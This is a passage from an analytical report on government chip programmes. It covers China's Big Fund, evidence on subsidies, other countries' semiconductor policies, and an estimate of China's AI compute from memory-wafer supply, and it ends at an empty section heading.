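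The comparison companies also have to be unaffected by the fund. If a funded company uses the money to hire engineers from rivals in the comparison group, the rivals' decline makes the fund look more effective than it was. If those rivals learn from the funded company's work or use its improved suppliers, the fund looks less effective than it was.

### Studies of the Big Fund

Bown and Wang (2024) consider semiconductors under-researched for such a prominent industry, but at least three studies have applied difference-in-differences to the Big Fund. All three found that it encouraged innovation.

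Zhang and Zheng (2021), in *国家产业投资基金与企业创新*, used data on listed Chinese companies from 2009 to 2019 to compare innovation before and after the fund's creation in 2014. They found significant increases in both the resources companies devoted to innovation and the results. Mei, Wu and Yang, in *Research on the innovation incentive effect of the National Industrial Investment Fund*, studied only listed chip companies, from 2009 to 2021, and accounted for the fund investing in them at different times. They found gains mainly in "substantive" innovation, which Chinese researchers usually measure by patents for inventions rather than for minor changes. Companies the fund backed obtained longer-term debt and more credit from their business partners. The fund's supervision also seemed to make managers less short-sighted and self-serving.

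The studies differ on which companies benefited. Zhang and Zheng found the effect mostly in large companies. Liu (2024), in *Can Industrial Investment Funds Incentivize Corporate Technological Innovation?*, studied listed companies from 2010 to 2020 and found it in young and small ones. Liu looked at the quality of innovation, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a policy with a strong and simple effect should produce more consistent results.

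A bigger problem is that the most important companies are largely missing from the samples. SMIC joined the mainland stock market only in July 2020 and CXMT in July 2026, while YMTC remains unlisted. Patents are also an indirect measure of progress in an industry where success depends on yield. Reported research spending is worse, because companies can relabel other expenses as research. Branstetter and colleagues cite a study of a Chinese tax break that found relabelling made up a substantial fraction of reported research. One advantage of the samples ending early is that they mostly avoid the years after October 2022, when the United States introduced its broadest chip controls.

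Other research gives some support to the fund's practice of taking minority stakes. *How state ownership affects corporate R&D* (Fu, Jian and Li, 2023) found that research at Chinese companies first rises and then falls as the state's share increases, with a minority stake working best. But the Big Fund is often one of several state investors in a chipmaker, so its small stake may be part of a large state holding.

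The evidence on guidance funds more generally has the same selection problem. *The effect of government-guided funds on target industries in development zones* covers 123 national high-tech zones from 2007 to 2019 and finds 5.5% more industrial activity in zones that received such funds. It attributes this partly to the private money the funds attracted. But officials probably favoured zones that were already doing well.

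Taking state money also has drawbacks that may put off the best private investors. In *Investing with the Government*, Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2024) ran a field experiment with Chinese private equity and venture capital firms. The firms rated invented profiles of possible investors, knowing that their answers would help match them with real ones. The researchers assigned the investors' characteristics at random, so selection could not distort the result. The average firm disliked investors with government ties, mainly because it feared interference, and the best-performing firms disliked them most. If state money mostly attracts firms that can't raise enough elsewhere, more of it may fund investments that would not otherwise have happened, but it will also finance weaker managers. A company planning a memory fab has less choice, since few private investors can provide tens of billions of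 yuan.

### Subsidies and productivity

Studies of ordinary subsidies are less favourable. Listed Chinese companies have had to disclose direct government subsidies since 2007, and Branstetter and colleagues found that the total grew from US$4 billion that year to US$29 billion in 2018. To measure productivity, they estimated for each industry

log(sales) = α + β log(workers) + γ log(assets) + δ log(materials) + ε.

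The researchers measured a company's productivity as the part of its sales that its workers, assets and materials do not explain. They then compared each company with itself over time to see whether productivity predicted subsidies, and vice versa.

The companies that received more subsidy were less productive, but larger and more profitable. Productivity fell very slightly after a company received more. Branstetter and colleagues used a language model and human checkers to sort the subsidies by purpose, and even those meant for research or better equipment had no significant effect on productivity. Subsidies in general were associated with higher employment in the year they arrived, but employment then declined, so some companies may have hired people temporarily to qualify. Interviews suggested that the results may also be weak because many companies pay brokers a commission to find subsidies,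 and their managers may hardly know what the government wanted in return.

The researchers call their analysis "largely descriptive". It covers only cash subsidies, not cheap loans, tax breaks, land or equity investments such as the Big Fund's. Its productivity measure also understates the performance of a growing chipmaker, which adds assets years before a new fab sells anything. If γ were 0.1, a company that doubled its assets while its workers, materials and sales stayed the same would appear 7% less productive, even if construction was going perfectly.

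Branstetter and Li (2022), in *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?*, used difference-in-differences to study listed companies in industries that the 2015 plan targeted. These companies received more innovation subsidies, but the study found little sign that their productivity, patenting or profits improved as a result.

A narrower programme worked better. From late 2007, China offered cheap loans and interest rebates to companies importing advanced machinery that no domestic company made. *Gains from targeting government subsidies and firm performance in China* reports lasting benefits, especially for private companies and those short of finance. For chipmakers, this suggests that state money is most useful when it buys foreign technology. Export controls now restrict some of the machines that such a programme would subsidise.

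Industrial policy seems to cost China's economy more than the government spends on it. Garcia-Macia and colleagues put the fiscal cost at about 4% of GDP a year and estimated that the policies also lower China's overall productivity by about 1.2% by directing labour and capital to the wrong places. Subsidies tend to make companies produce too much, while trade and regulatory barriers make them produce too little. The 1.2% measures the effect of misallocation, so it leaves out what China gained when subsidised companies learned to make new products. It also covers all favoured sectors, of which chips are a small part.

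### Shipbuilding

Chinese shipbuilding is the best-studied case of a large industrial push. In the 2000s the government set out to make China the world's largest shipbuilder, but it published no full account of the subsidies. Economists therefore modelled how shipyards decide what to build, inferred the shipyards' costs from their behaviour, and treated an otherwise unexplained fall in Chinese costs as a subsidy.

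Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur used this approach with data on shipyards worldwide. Their model also covered decisions to open, expand or close a yard, so they could estimate what would have happened without the support. China's policy greatly increased its output and market share but brought little long-term profit or innovation, and the costs exceeded the benefits. Subsidies for production and investment could be justified if market share was valuable in itself, but subsidies for opening yards were wasteful because they attracted too many inefficient ones.

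In a 2025 talk summarised in Balsinde's *Industrial Policy in the Global Economy*, the economist Pinelopi Goldberg explained that China's gains in shipbuilding came largely at the expense of Japan and South Korea. Shipping customers also benefited, because the subsidies lowered freight rates by about 6%. Most of the extra ships would not have been built in China without the subsidies, but the policy was still a poor investment.

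Goldberg expects subsidies to work better in younger industries, where companies learn more from production. Advanced chips fit that description better than ships do. But China could buy most of what it needed to build ships, and it can't buy most of what it needs to make advanced chips. The closest parallel is probably the waste from subsidising too many new yards, since many Chinese cities have wanted their own fab.

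### How large the support is

Goldberg and colleagues conclude, partly from a comparison with South Korea, that China's chip support is not exceptional for the size of its market. Multiplying their ratios by average GDP gives each country's total for 2010 to 2022.

| | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual GDP (US$ trillion) | 12 | 1.5 |
| Total chip support (US$ billion) | about 500 | about 77 |
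| Support per US$1,000 of annual GDP | $42 | $51 |
| The same without Chinese local spending | $4 | $51 |

The Big Fund accounts for only US$47 billion of the Chinese total. Nearly all the rest is the research firm JW Insights' estimate of provincial spending from 2016 to 2022, and Goldberg and colleagues warn that this estimate may include the Big Fund. If it does, they have counted the fund twice, and China's ratio should be about $38. That error would be small compared with leaving out the provinces, as many international comparisons do. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024) also puts Chinese investment at hundreds of billions of dollars.

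Dividing support by GDP measures its burden on the country. Measured per dollar of chips produced, China's support would look much larger than South Korea's, because chips make up a far bigger part of the Korean economy. The totals also include the full value of loans and equity, some of which the state will get back.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tried to isolate the subsidy in a 2019 report on 21 chip companies with about two thirds of the industry's revenue. Goldberg and colleagues explain that the report estimated the return investors would normally require from a chip company. If a company with state shareholders earned less than that in any year from 2014 to 2018, the OECD counted the shortfall as below-market equity. Several Chinese companies received a lot of support by this measure. Samsung and Intel were among the biggest recipients of grants and tax breaks.

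The OECD's method tends to exaggerate the subsidy to young factories. Suppose a state puts 10 billion yuan into a fab, and investors normally require 10% a year. The fab earns nothing for four years and then pays out 3 billion yuan a year for ten years. Discounted at 10%, those payments are worth 12.6 billion yuan at the start, so a private investor should have been willing to make the same deal. The method would still record a subsidy of 1 billion yuan in each of the first four years. It also can't include failed companies that never published accounts, or private ones such as Huawei's chip-design arm.

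A third approach infers subsidies from prices. *International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhasz and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Chinese foundries' costs are 8.6% below Taiwan's, after adjusting for wages, technology and experience. Costs in South Korea, Europe, Japan, the United States and Singapore are also 7.5% to 9.4% below Taiwan's, so China doesn't stand out as it should if its production subsidies were unusually large. The data end in 2019, and the results are sensitive to the model's details. This version put the learning rate at 44%, twice the figure in the 2026 paper. The method also can't detect money for research or for companies that haven't yet sold any wafers, which is where much of China's support goes.

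### Export controls and home demand

The Big Fund began in 2014, before nearly all the relevant American controls. The United States blacklisted Huawei in May 2019, and Phase II followed that autumn. The broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools came in October 2022, and Phase III followed in May 2024. The Strategist's *China strengthens state direction in latest semiconductor-industry push* describes Phase III as a response partly to the sanctions and partly to the fraud and disappointing results of earlier funding. Fortune (2024) says the successes of Chinese chipmakers may also have encouraged the government to spend more. In that case, some of the correlation between money and progress exists because progress led to more money.

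Controls on foreign chips and tools send customers to Chinese suppliers and give those customers a reason to help the suppliers improve. Yicai Global's *China's semiconductor multi-link breakthrough gradually* reports that Chinese customers in high-performance computing and communications were helping to test domestic chip-design software. Shengmei Shanghai, which makes wafer-cleaning machines, increased its revenue by 35% in 2023, the first full year of the broad controls. Many other Chinese toolmakers reported growing orders.

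The Big Fund put only a small part of its early money into equipment, so its investments in toolmakers don't explain this growth well. Demand created by the controls explains it better, but state money still played a part because state-backed fabs placed many of the orders.

Controls have the opposite effect on companies that need what they block. According to Balsinde, Goldberg's research suggests that the controls have slowed China's technical progress. SMIC gained customers who could no longer use TSMC but lost access to better machines. Comparing SMIC before and after 2022 would mix both effects with the effect of the additional state money.

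### Huawei, engineers and imported machines

Huawei spent about 180 billion yuan on research and development in 2024. The first two phases of the Big Fund together raised 343 billion yuan, less than Huawei would spend in two years at that rate. Only part of Huawei's budget goes to chips, but without the company's designs SMIC would have had little reason to make large AI dies. The Big Fund owns no part of Huawei, which belongs to its employees. But Huawei receives government grants and sells a lot of equipment to state-owned telecom operators, so it isn't independent of the state.

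Experienced engineers also brought knowledge that money alone could not have produced. Liang Mong-song, who had worked at TSMC and Samsung, became SMIC's co-chief executive in 2017, two years before it began 14 nm production. Goldberg and colleagues list cross-border recruitment among the likely ways foundries learn from each other. State funding may have helped attract such people by paying for the factories they wanted to run, so their contribution is hard to separate from the fund's.

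The same is true of imported machines. If a fab needs both 50 billion yuan of state money and a set of foreign tools, taking away either one stops all production. By that measure, each accounts for all of the output, and their shares add up to 200%. A more useful measure is how much another billion yuan would add with the tools China can currently get. For advanced logic, that is probably much less than before the export controls, when the same money could buy better machines.

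These explanations don't apply equally to every company. YMTC and CXMT both started in 2016 with mostly public money, when Chinese buyers could freely import memory, so protected demand can't explain why anyone built them. It is also hard to think of a private investor who would have paid for either. State money was therefore probably essential to China's memory industry, though imported machines were too.

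SMIC is a less clear case because it was founded in 2000 and had private customers and shareholders long before the Big Fund. By 2018, GlobalFoundries and Taiwan's UMC, which were larger than SMIC and had better access to foreign tools, had both decided that developing 7 nm processes was too expensive. SMIC likely continued because it had patient state shareholders and because Huawei needed a domestic supplier, though GlobalFoundries also belonged to a state investor, Abu Dhabi's Mubadala. The argument that state money caused the progress is weakest for the design of the Ascend chips, because Huawei could pay for most of that work itself.

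### Low averages and a few successes

A policy can have poor average results and still produce a few companies that matter a great deal. Suppose a state subsidises 100 companies, of which 97 become 2% less productive and three become 50% more productive. The average change is −0.4%, so a study that gives each company equal weight would find a small drop in productivity. If the three are the country's only makers of flash memory, DRAM and advanced logic, the government may still consider the policy a success. NewsDay's *The Hidden Costs of China's Industrial Policy*, by the economists who produced the IMF estimate, says that the policies helped to develop specific industries and technologies but cost money and reduced efficiency.

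Defenders of the Big Fund could misuse this argument, however, because a few companies in any group of 100 will do very well. The successes count as evidence for the fund only if similar companies rarely succeed without state money. This seems likely for memory, since no purely private Chinese company has reached the same scale. Chip design has enough private companies for a proper comparison.

The most useful new evidence would be the fund's records of companies it considered but rejected, particularly those it nearly backed. Dated figures for yields and unit costs at SMIC and CXMT would also help. If these improved soon after new capital arrived and before the companies gained new customers, the money probably mattered more than the protected market. The fund's share sales offer another test, since a company that keeps investing and improving after the fund sells its shares may not have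 needed the fund for as long as it stayed.

Loosening export controls would help measure the effect of protected demand. If Chinese companies could freely buy Nvidia's chips again and quickly abandoned domestic ones, that would show the controls had sustained much of the market for domestic chips. The December 2025 decision to allow sales of the H200 could have been such a test, but Nvidia's share of the Chinese market still fell to zero. That outcome is hard to interpret because official pressure to buy Chinese chips can protect domestic suppliers even when the United States permits exports.

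## What other countries' chip programmes have delivered

The governments of Taiwan and South Korea directed their chip industries heavily, as China's has, but American companies sold those industries technology, and both reached the frontier. The United States, Japan and the European Union have good access to advanced technology today, yet their recent programmes have produced very different results.

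### Taiwan and the founding of TSMC

Taiwan's chip programme began in 1976, when the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a public laboratory, licensed a chipmaking process from the American company RCA and sent engineers there for training. ITRI then built a pilot plant and repeatedly upgraded it to newer processes. Goldberg and colleagues point out that the state carried all the risk of this early research. ITRI passed the results to private companies through licences and spin-offs, including the foundries UMC and, in 1987, TSMC.

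According to Bown and Wang, Taiwan's government put about US$100 million into TSMC for just under half of the shares. The Dutch electronics company Philips took more than a quarter, licensed technology to TSMC and became an early customer. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments. The state supplied much of the money, but a good part of the technology, experience and demand came from abroad. TSMC designed no chips, so American designers could send it their plans without helping a competitor. Between 1989 and 1999, Taiwan's share of US chip imports doubled from 4.5% to 9%.

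Few public investments have paid better than the US$100 million Taiwan's government originally put into TSMC. Deng (2026), in *TSMC pledges extra US$100b for Arizona fab expansion*, reports that TSMC earned NT$706.6 billion (US$22 billion) in the second quarter of 2026. A Taiwanese government fund still owns about 6.4% of the company, so its share of that quarter's profit was about US$1.4 billion, or 14 times the original investment before adjusting for inflation. However, the state spent more than US$100 million, because it also gave chip companies cheap loans, tax breaks and low-cost land.

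### South Korea's licensed memory technology

South Korea's income per head was US$459, about the same as Guatemala's, when its government made semiconductors a strategic industry in the late 1970s. It worked through large conglomerates, above all Samsung, Hyundai and Goldstar (now LG). Its main tool was directed credit, meaning banks lent cheaply to companies pursuing the government's priorities. The state also protected the home market and paid for most of the country's chip research through the 1980s.

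The technology was largely American. Micron licensed some of its memory technology to Samsung in the early 1980s, and Goldberg and colleagues cite a count of 22 alliances between the three conglomerates and foreign companies from 1983 to 1985. Each conglomerate also bought companies in the United States to get access to their engineers. Japanese chipmakers were much less willing to share their knowledge because they expected the Koreans to become competitors.

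Korea's communications ministry decided which telephone switching equipment the country's networks bought, and it used that power to persuade foreign suppliers such as Ericsson to share designs and train public researchers. China later sought similar bargains with foreign chipmakers but mostly failed. Market size can't fully explain the different outcomes, because Korea's market was far smaller than China's. Another difference is that Korea was an American ally in the Cold War.

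South Korea also benefited from timing. In 1986 Japan agreed, under threat of American tariffs, to limit its chip exports. Bown and Wang explain that the resulting higher prices made it profitable for newcomers to enter the market. South Korea's share of US chip imports rose from 6% in 1987 to 16% in 1999, and by 2000 Samsung and Hyundai were among the world's ten largest chip companies. The chip businesses of Hyundai and Goldstar later became SK Hynix, the leading maker of HBM. The industrial programme of the 1980s therefore contributed to the production of the component that Huawei now finds hardest to obtain.

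### What the successes shared

Taiwan and South Korea both had foreign technology, customers abroad, and private or foreign partners with their own money at risk. Export customers may have been the most useful check on waste, because a ministry can order a state telecom company to buy a poor domestic chip but can't order an American computer maker to do so. Officials could therefore use sales abroad to judge which companies deserved more support. Chinese AI chips have barely been tested this way, since almost all of their buyers are in China.

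In both countries the government also stepped back as the companies matured. Japan followed a similar path earlier. Its trade ministry reviewed companies' applications to license foreign technology. In 40% of them, it forced changes that favoured the Japanese side. Japanese companies' share of world chip sales fell from 50.3% in 1988 to 10.0% in 2019, according to 吳 (2026) in *日本Rapidus獲政府2.3兆日圓力挺 挑戰2奈米晶片盼重振半導體榮光*. 吳 attributes the decline partly to the 1986 trade agreement and partly to the industry's split into chip designers and foundries, which Japan's integrated companies were slow to follow.

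Europe is the best example of a programme that failed even though its chipmakers could buy any machine they wanted, including ASML's. In 2013 the European Commission set out to raise Europe's share of world chip production from about 10% to closer to its share of world GDP, which would have meant doubling the value of production by 2020–2025. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025) found that European capacity grew by 63% between 2012 and 2022, but Europe's share fell because the rest of the world expanded faster.

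Europe's goal was as ambitious as Taiwan's or Korea's, but it spent less. Fourteen of the main recipients got approval for €2.3 billion of public money between 2014 and 2020, less than TSMC now earns in two weeks. Europe's failure is therefore better evidence that access is not enough than that large subsidies don't work.

Abu Dhabi's wealthy state investor formed GlobalFoundries with the American chip designer AMD in 2009, which gave the new company working factories and a large customer from the start. Even so, GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7 nm process in 2018. It listed in New York three years later at a value of about US$25 billion, so the state kept a valuable company, but one that was no longer trying to make the most advanced chips.

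### The United States and TSMC Arizona

The CHIPS Act provides US$39 billion in grants and a tax credit for new factories, which Congress raised from 25% to 35% of the cost in 2025. TSMC's plant in Arizona is the Act's clearest success so far. TSMC won US$6.6 billion of the grants, and its total American commitment has reached US$265 billion (James, 2026, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*). TSMC's grants are only 2.5% of that sum, so the tax credit is likely to matter far more.

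TSMC's first Arizona fab makes 4 nm chips for Nvidia and others. In *台積電亞利桑那廠營運規模擴大 第二季營收突破400億元*, 何 (2026) reports that the site's revenue passed NT$40 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about 3% of TSMC's total. Its profit was just under NT$19 billion. It first made a profit in early 2025, less than five years after TSMC announced the project.

TSMC doesn't publish the number of AI chips it makes there, but revenue gives a rough idea of the plant's capacity. NT$40 billion is about US$1.25 billion, or 62,000 wafers at an assumed price of US$20,000 each. Suppose a wafer holds enough working dies for 15 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and each chip is worth 2.5 H100-equivalents. Chinese factories made the main parts of AI chips worth about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. Making the logic dies for that much compute in Arizona would take

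500,000 ÷ (15 × 2.5) ≈ 13,000 wafers,

or about a fifth of one quarter's output. The price and the yield are guesses, and the plant also makes other kinds of chips. Even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of three, a single good fab could match China's current domestic output of AI logic within a year.

State investment has not yet enabled the United States to make a complete AI chip domestically. TSMC does most of its advanced packaging in Taiwan, so some dies made in Arizona are shipped there to be packaged, and much of the high-bandwidth memory comes from South Korea. TSMC has begun building its first packaging plant in Arizona.

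TSMC's next fabs in Arizona are on a slower schedule than those in Taiwan. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that equipment was due to arrive at the second fab in late 2026 and at the third in September 2027. TSMC plans volume production of 3 nm chips at the second fab in the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The company began making 3 nm chips in Taiwan at the end of 2022, so Arizona will be nearly five years behind. American production therefore only partly insures against losing Taiwan's fabs, and only for older processes.

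It is unclear how much of this the subsidy caused. TSMC announced the first fab in May 2020, two years before the CHIPS Act became law, although it expected government help. American customers wanted local supply, and the threat of tariffs gave TSMC another reason to build. The tax credit may at least have affected the timing. Under the law as passed in 2022, a project had to begin construction by the end of 2026 to qualify. TSMC broke ground on its fifth fab on 4 December.

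In August 2025 the US government acquired just under 10% of Intel for US$8.9 billion, using grants that Intel had been awarded but not yet received. Intel got little more money than the government had already promised, so the deal did not add much to what it could build. Taxpayers stand to gain if Intel's share price rises. But the government also gave up its right to recover some earlier grants, and as a large shareholder it may find it harder to let Intel fail, which could reduce the pressure on the company to control its costs.

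### Japan's Rapidus

Rapidus is the closest foreign equivalent to China's attempt to create an advanced chipmaker with state money. Eight large Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, founded it in 2022, according to 凤凰网科技's *日本“全村希望” Rapidus宣布推迟尖端芯片生产* (2026). It is trying to go straight to 2 nm chips, using EUV machines from ASML and a process developed with IBM.

Nearly all of Rapidus's money is public. 吳 puts government research support at ¥2.354 trillion. TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026) reports a further ¥150 billion equity investment in June 2026, which took the government's total to ¥2.6 trillion. That total matches the sum of the research support, the June investment and an earlier equity investment of ¥100 billion. Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026) gives the company's total share capital as ¥425 billion, so private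 investors have supplied about ¥175 billion, or about 6% of the combined research support and capital.

The state's first ¥100 billion made up more than a third of the company's capital at the time, but TrendForce reports that it came with only 11.5% of the votes. Private shareholders therefore control a company that the state mostly funds. This may keep politics out of management, but it also means that the people in charge have little of their own money at risk.

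Rapidus has EUV machines running and has made a 2 nm prototype. But *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) found that by July the company had no committed customer for large volumes. The Japanese state is trying to create customers for it. TrendForce describes subsidies of up to ¥58.5 billion for Fujitsu and ¥17.5 billion for IBM Japan to develop AI chips that Rapidus is likely to manufacture. These orders would help Rapidus, but they would not test whether foreign customers prefer it to TSMC.

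On 3 December 2026 Rapidus delayed its most advanced products, chips for AI data centres, to fiscal 2028 or later, according to Design & Reuse's *Japan's Rapidus delays full-scale AI chip production to 2028*. Rapidus said AI customers had asked for higher performance, so it had to revise the process design kit, the set of rules and models that designers need before they can use a factory. The company still plans to start making 2 nm chips for cars and robots in the second half of fiscal 2027, between October 2027 and March 2028.

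Japan's Nikkei newspaper, as relayed by 环球网, also reported slow progress at the factory on the processors' memory cells and difficulty with the techniques needed for stable mass production. TSMC has been making 2 nm chips in quantity for Apple since the summer of 2026. If Rapidus keeps to its new schedule, its AI chips will be at least a year and a half behind TSMC's. SMIC's best process is at least five years behind TSMC's, but SMIC sells millions of chips made on its advanced processes, while Rapidus has sold none.

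### The EU Chips Act

The EU's second attempt, which became law in September 2023, has more money and a clearer target of 20% of the world's chip production by value in 2030. The European Court of Auditors puts the EU's share at 9.9% in 2019 and 9.8% in 2022, and the Commission's own forecast for 2030 is only 11.7%. The auditors considered the law very unlikely to reach the target.

The European Commission announced that the EU Chips Act would mobilise at least €86 billion, but half of this was private investment, and the Commission directly manages only about €4.5 billion. National governments provide most of the public money, and nobody has the authority to make them follow a common plan. ASML estimated in 2022 that Europe would need US$66 billion of investment just to keep an 8% share and US$264 billion, about three times the amount the Commission announced, to reach 20%.

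Advanced chips are the weakest part of the programme. The auditors counted 13 existing or possible projects that qualified as the first of their kind in Europe. Only four had approval for state aid. Only two involved processes below 5 nm, the kind most useful for AI, and the chipmaker behind them had put both on hold. Intel cancelled its planned factory in Magdeburg, Germany, in July 2025. TSMC is building a fab in Dresden with several European partners, but it will make older kinds of chips, mainly for cars and industry.

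A factory takes four or five years to build, so a project approved now would probably start production after the 2030 deadline. The auditors also worried about paying for projects that would have gone ahead anyway. The EU lets companies start work before it approves their aid, which saves time but favours companies willing to build without it. Among the 14 recipients, planned company spending per public euro fell from €2.65 in 2014–2020 to €1.53 in 2021–2027. The later projects may be riskier, or the companies may have learned to ask for more aid.

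### Buying compute instead of making it

A rich state can also buy AI chips instead of building factories to make them. Abu Dhabi set up the AI investment company MGX in 2024, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched Humain, which builds data centres, in 2025. MGX has invested in American AI companies and infrastructure, so some of its money buys a share in compute outside the Gulf.

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to Humain and the same number to G42, an Abu Dhabi company that helped found MGX. If each chip is worth about 3.4 H100s, the two licences cover up to about 240,000 H100-equivalents. That is nearly half the compute China obtained in 2026 from chips whose main parts came from its own factories. The Gulf companies needed no lithography machines or chipmaking experience, but they did need the licences,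 which came six months after Humain and Nvidia announced their first big order.

The EU plans to buy compute as well. In November 2026 Xinhua reported that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had described plans for seven AI data centres, called "gigafactories", costing about €30 billion. The Commission has described a gigafactory as a site with around 100,000 advanced AI chips, so seven would need about 700,000. At Epoch AI's assumed price of US$40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the chips alone would cost US$28 billion, leaving little for buildings, power and networks unless the sites are smaller or the budget grows.

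If Europe installed 700,000 B300s, it would gain about 2.4 million H100-equivalents, nearly five times what China's domestic chips added in 2026. It would still depend on Nvidia for new chips and on TSMC to make them. If supplies stopped and a fifth of its chips broke down or became obsolete each year, only about half would be left after three years (0.8³ = 0.51). A country with its own factories can keep replacing old chips, as long as it can still get parts and service for its chipmaking machines.

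Buying chips also adds less to the world's total compute than making them. When TSMC and the HBM makers are already producing all they can, a Gulf or European order mostly takes chips that another customer would have bought. Large advance orders may encourage suppliers to expand, but new factories take years to build. A national forecast therefore has to treat imported and domestically produced chips separately, even though both work equally well in a data centre.

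### Comparing the programmes

| Programme | State money | Main instruments | Source of technology | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, from 1976 | About US$100 million in TSMC, plus research and tax breaks | Public laboratory, equity | RCA, Philips | World's leading foundry |
| South Korea, from the late 1970s | No reliable total | Cheap credit, public research | Micron and other American companies | World's leading maker of HBM |
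| EU strategy of 2013 | €2.3 billion for 14 main recipients | Research grants, state aid | Own and imported | Missed its goal; replaced by the Chips Act |
| US CHIPS Act | US$39 billion in grants, plus tax credits | Grants, tax credits, Intel stake | TSMC, Intel | AI dies in volume; fifth TSMC fab begun |
| Rapidus | ¥2.6 trillion | Research support, equity | IBM, ASML | Prototype; AI chips delayed to fiscal 2028 or later |
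| EU Chips Act | Part of a planned €86 billion | State aid, research grants | TSMC and European companies | Few advanced projects; 20% target out of reach |
| Gulf funds | Not fully disclosed | Equity, chip purchases | Imported Nvidia chips | Growing stock, dependent on licences |
| China's Big Fund | 687 billion yuan raised | Equity | Imported machines, domestic designs | About 2% of Nvidia's compute from mainly Chinese-made chips |

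The amount of money explains little of this pattern. The European Court of Auditors compared chip incentives announced up to May 2024 and put China's at €135.2 billion, South Korea's at €52.4 billion, American grants at €37.1 billion, and Japan's and Taiwan's at €16.7 billion each. These totals mix grants with equity and tax breaks, but Taiwan's companies lead the world despite one of the smallest totals, and Taiwan had done most of the difficult work decades before these incentives.

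Taiwan and South Korea are hard to reconcile with the waste view. Their officials invested heavily in an industry that hardly existed at home, and it succeeded. Harjani's narrower argument about the balance between the state and private companies fits these cases better, because both governments relied on companies that had to satisfy foreign customers. Europe's experience gives the waste view some support, though much of the announced money there never reached a factory.

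Success took a long time, which supports the learning view. The Big Fund is now twelve years old. Twelve years after the RCA licence, TSMC was one year old and far from the frontier, so an observer in 1988 could easily have called Taiwan's programme a disappointment. The comparison is somewhat generous to China, whose government had supported chipmaking for decades before it set up the fund. TSMC's Arizona fabs and Rapidus will provide another test. Both can buy EUV machines, but only TSMC has decades of experience with volume production. If Rapidus' yields stay well below TSMC's, inexperience will be the most likely reason.

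The European and GlobalFoundries cases show that access to the best chipmaking tools isn't sufficient, though it is probably necessary. China has done better in memory than Europe has, despite worse access, which suggests that persistent spending can achieve a good deal without the best tools. The access view is strongest for advanced logic, where Rapidus could attempt 2 nm within three years of its founding because it could buy the tools that SMIC lacks.

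These conclusions rest on a handful of countries, and most historians study the successful ones. Suppose 20 countries had tried to build a chip industry using foreign technology, and three had succeeded. Researchers who studied only those three would find foreign technology in every case, although only 15% of the countries that used it had succeeded. They would also credit the three countries' subsidies, even if the other 17 had paid similar ones. Rapidus is useful evidence partly because people are studying it before they know whether it will succeed.

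## Forecasting national AI compute from this record

A forecast of a country's AI chip production can use the same arithmetic as the counts for 2026:

yearly compute = chips finished × performance per chip

chips finished = min(logic, memory, packaging)

Each term in the minimum is the number of chips that stage could supply parts for. State money raises the total only if it increases the smallest of the three terms or makes each chip more powerful, in time for the year being forecast. A forecaster therefore needs data on wafer counts, yields and delays more than on budgets.

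The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is itself limited by the scarcest of its three parts. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* divides HBM into the DRAM dies, a base die that routes signals in and out of the stack, and the packaging that holds them together. The part that holds CXMT back may differ with each generation.

### From memory wafers to Ascend chips

Epoch AI assumes that HBM limits Huawei's output through 2028, so its projection is mostly a projection of Chinese memory. If logic or packaging runs short first, the results are upper bounds. The calculation has five steps:

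1. Estimate how many wafers a month CXMT uses for HBM at the end of each year.
2. Count only wafers started at least five months before the end of the forecast year, because a wafer takes about that long to become part of a finished chip.
3. Multiply by the yield.
4. Take Huawei's share of CXMT's memory, which falls as Cambricon and others expand, and add the output of XMC, a smaller memory maker. Epoch AI assumes XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei.
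5. Divide by the memory each chip needs, allow for packaging failures and multiply by performance per chip.

The wafer figures come from *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), which puts CXMT's HBM production at 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, out of 265,000 in total. The third column below assumes that HBM production rises steadily between year-ends, from almost nothing at the start of 2025.

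| Year | HBM wafers a month at year-end | Wafers started in time for that year's chips | Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30,000 | 106,000 | 75% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 385,000 | 70% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 726,000 | 65% |

Multiplying the 2026 year-end rate by 12 would give 360,000 wafers, more than three times the realistic number.

Wang and colleagues think about 35% of CXMT's HBM dies work and 70% of the stacks survive assembly, for a combined yield of about 25%. If a wafer holds 500 dies (an assumption) and a stack needs eight, then in 2026 CXMT can make

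106,000 × 500 × 0.25 ÷ 8 ≈ 1.7 million stacks.

Huawei's share and XMC's output total 1.4 million memory stacks. Each Ascend 950DT needs four, so if a fifth of the chips fail in packaging, Huawei would finish about 280,000. That is fairly close to the 240,000 in Epoch AI's more detailed model. At the same yield, the 2027 wafers would be enough for roughly 0.3–0.5 million H100-equivalents, depending on which Ascend chip gets the memory.

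Epoch AI projects that Chinese HBM alone will support just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. The uncertainty is large, but even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals, Nvidia's output is more than 20 times larger.

The projection seems to require a big improvement in yield. Huawei's main chip in 2028 should be the Ascend 960, whose 960DT version has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). A million 960DTs would need about 12 times as much memory as 240,000 of the 96-gigabyte 950DTs. The number of wafers grows only sevenfold and Huawei's share shrinks, so each wafer would have to provide about twice as much usable memory.

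### Delays and CXMT's incentives

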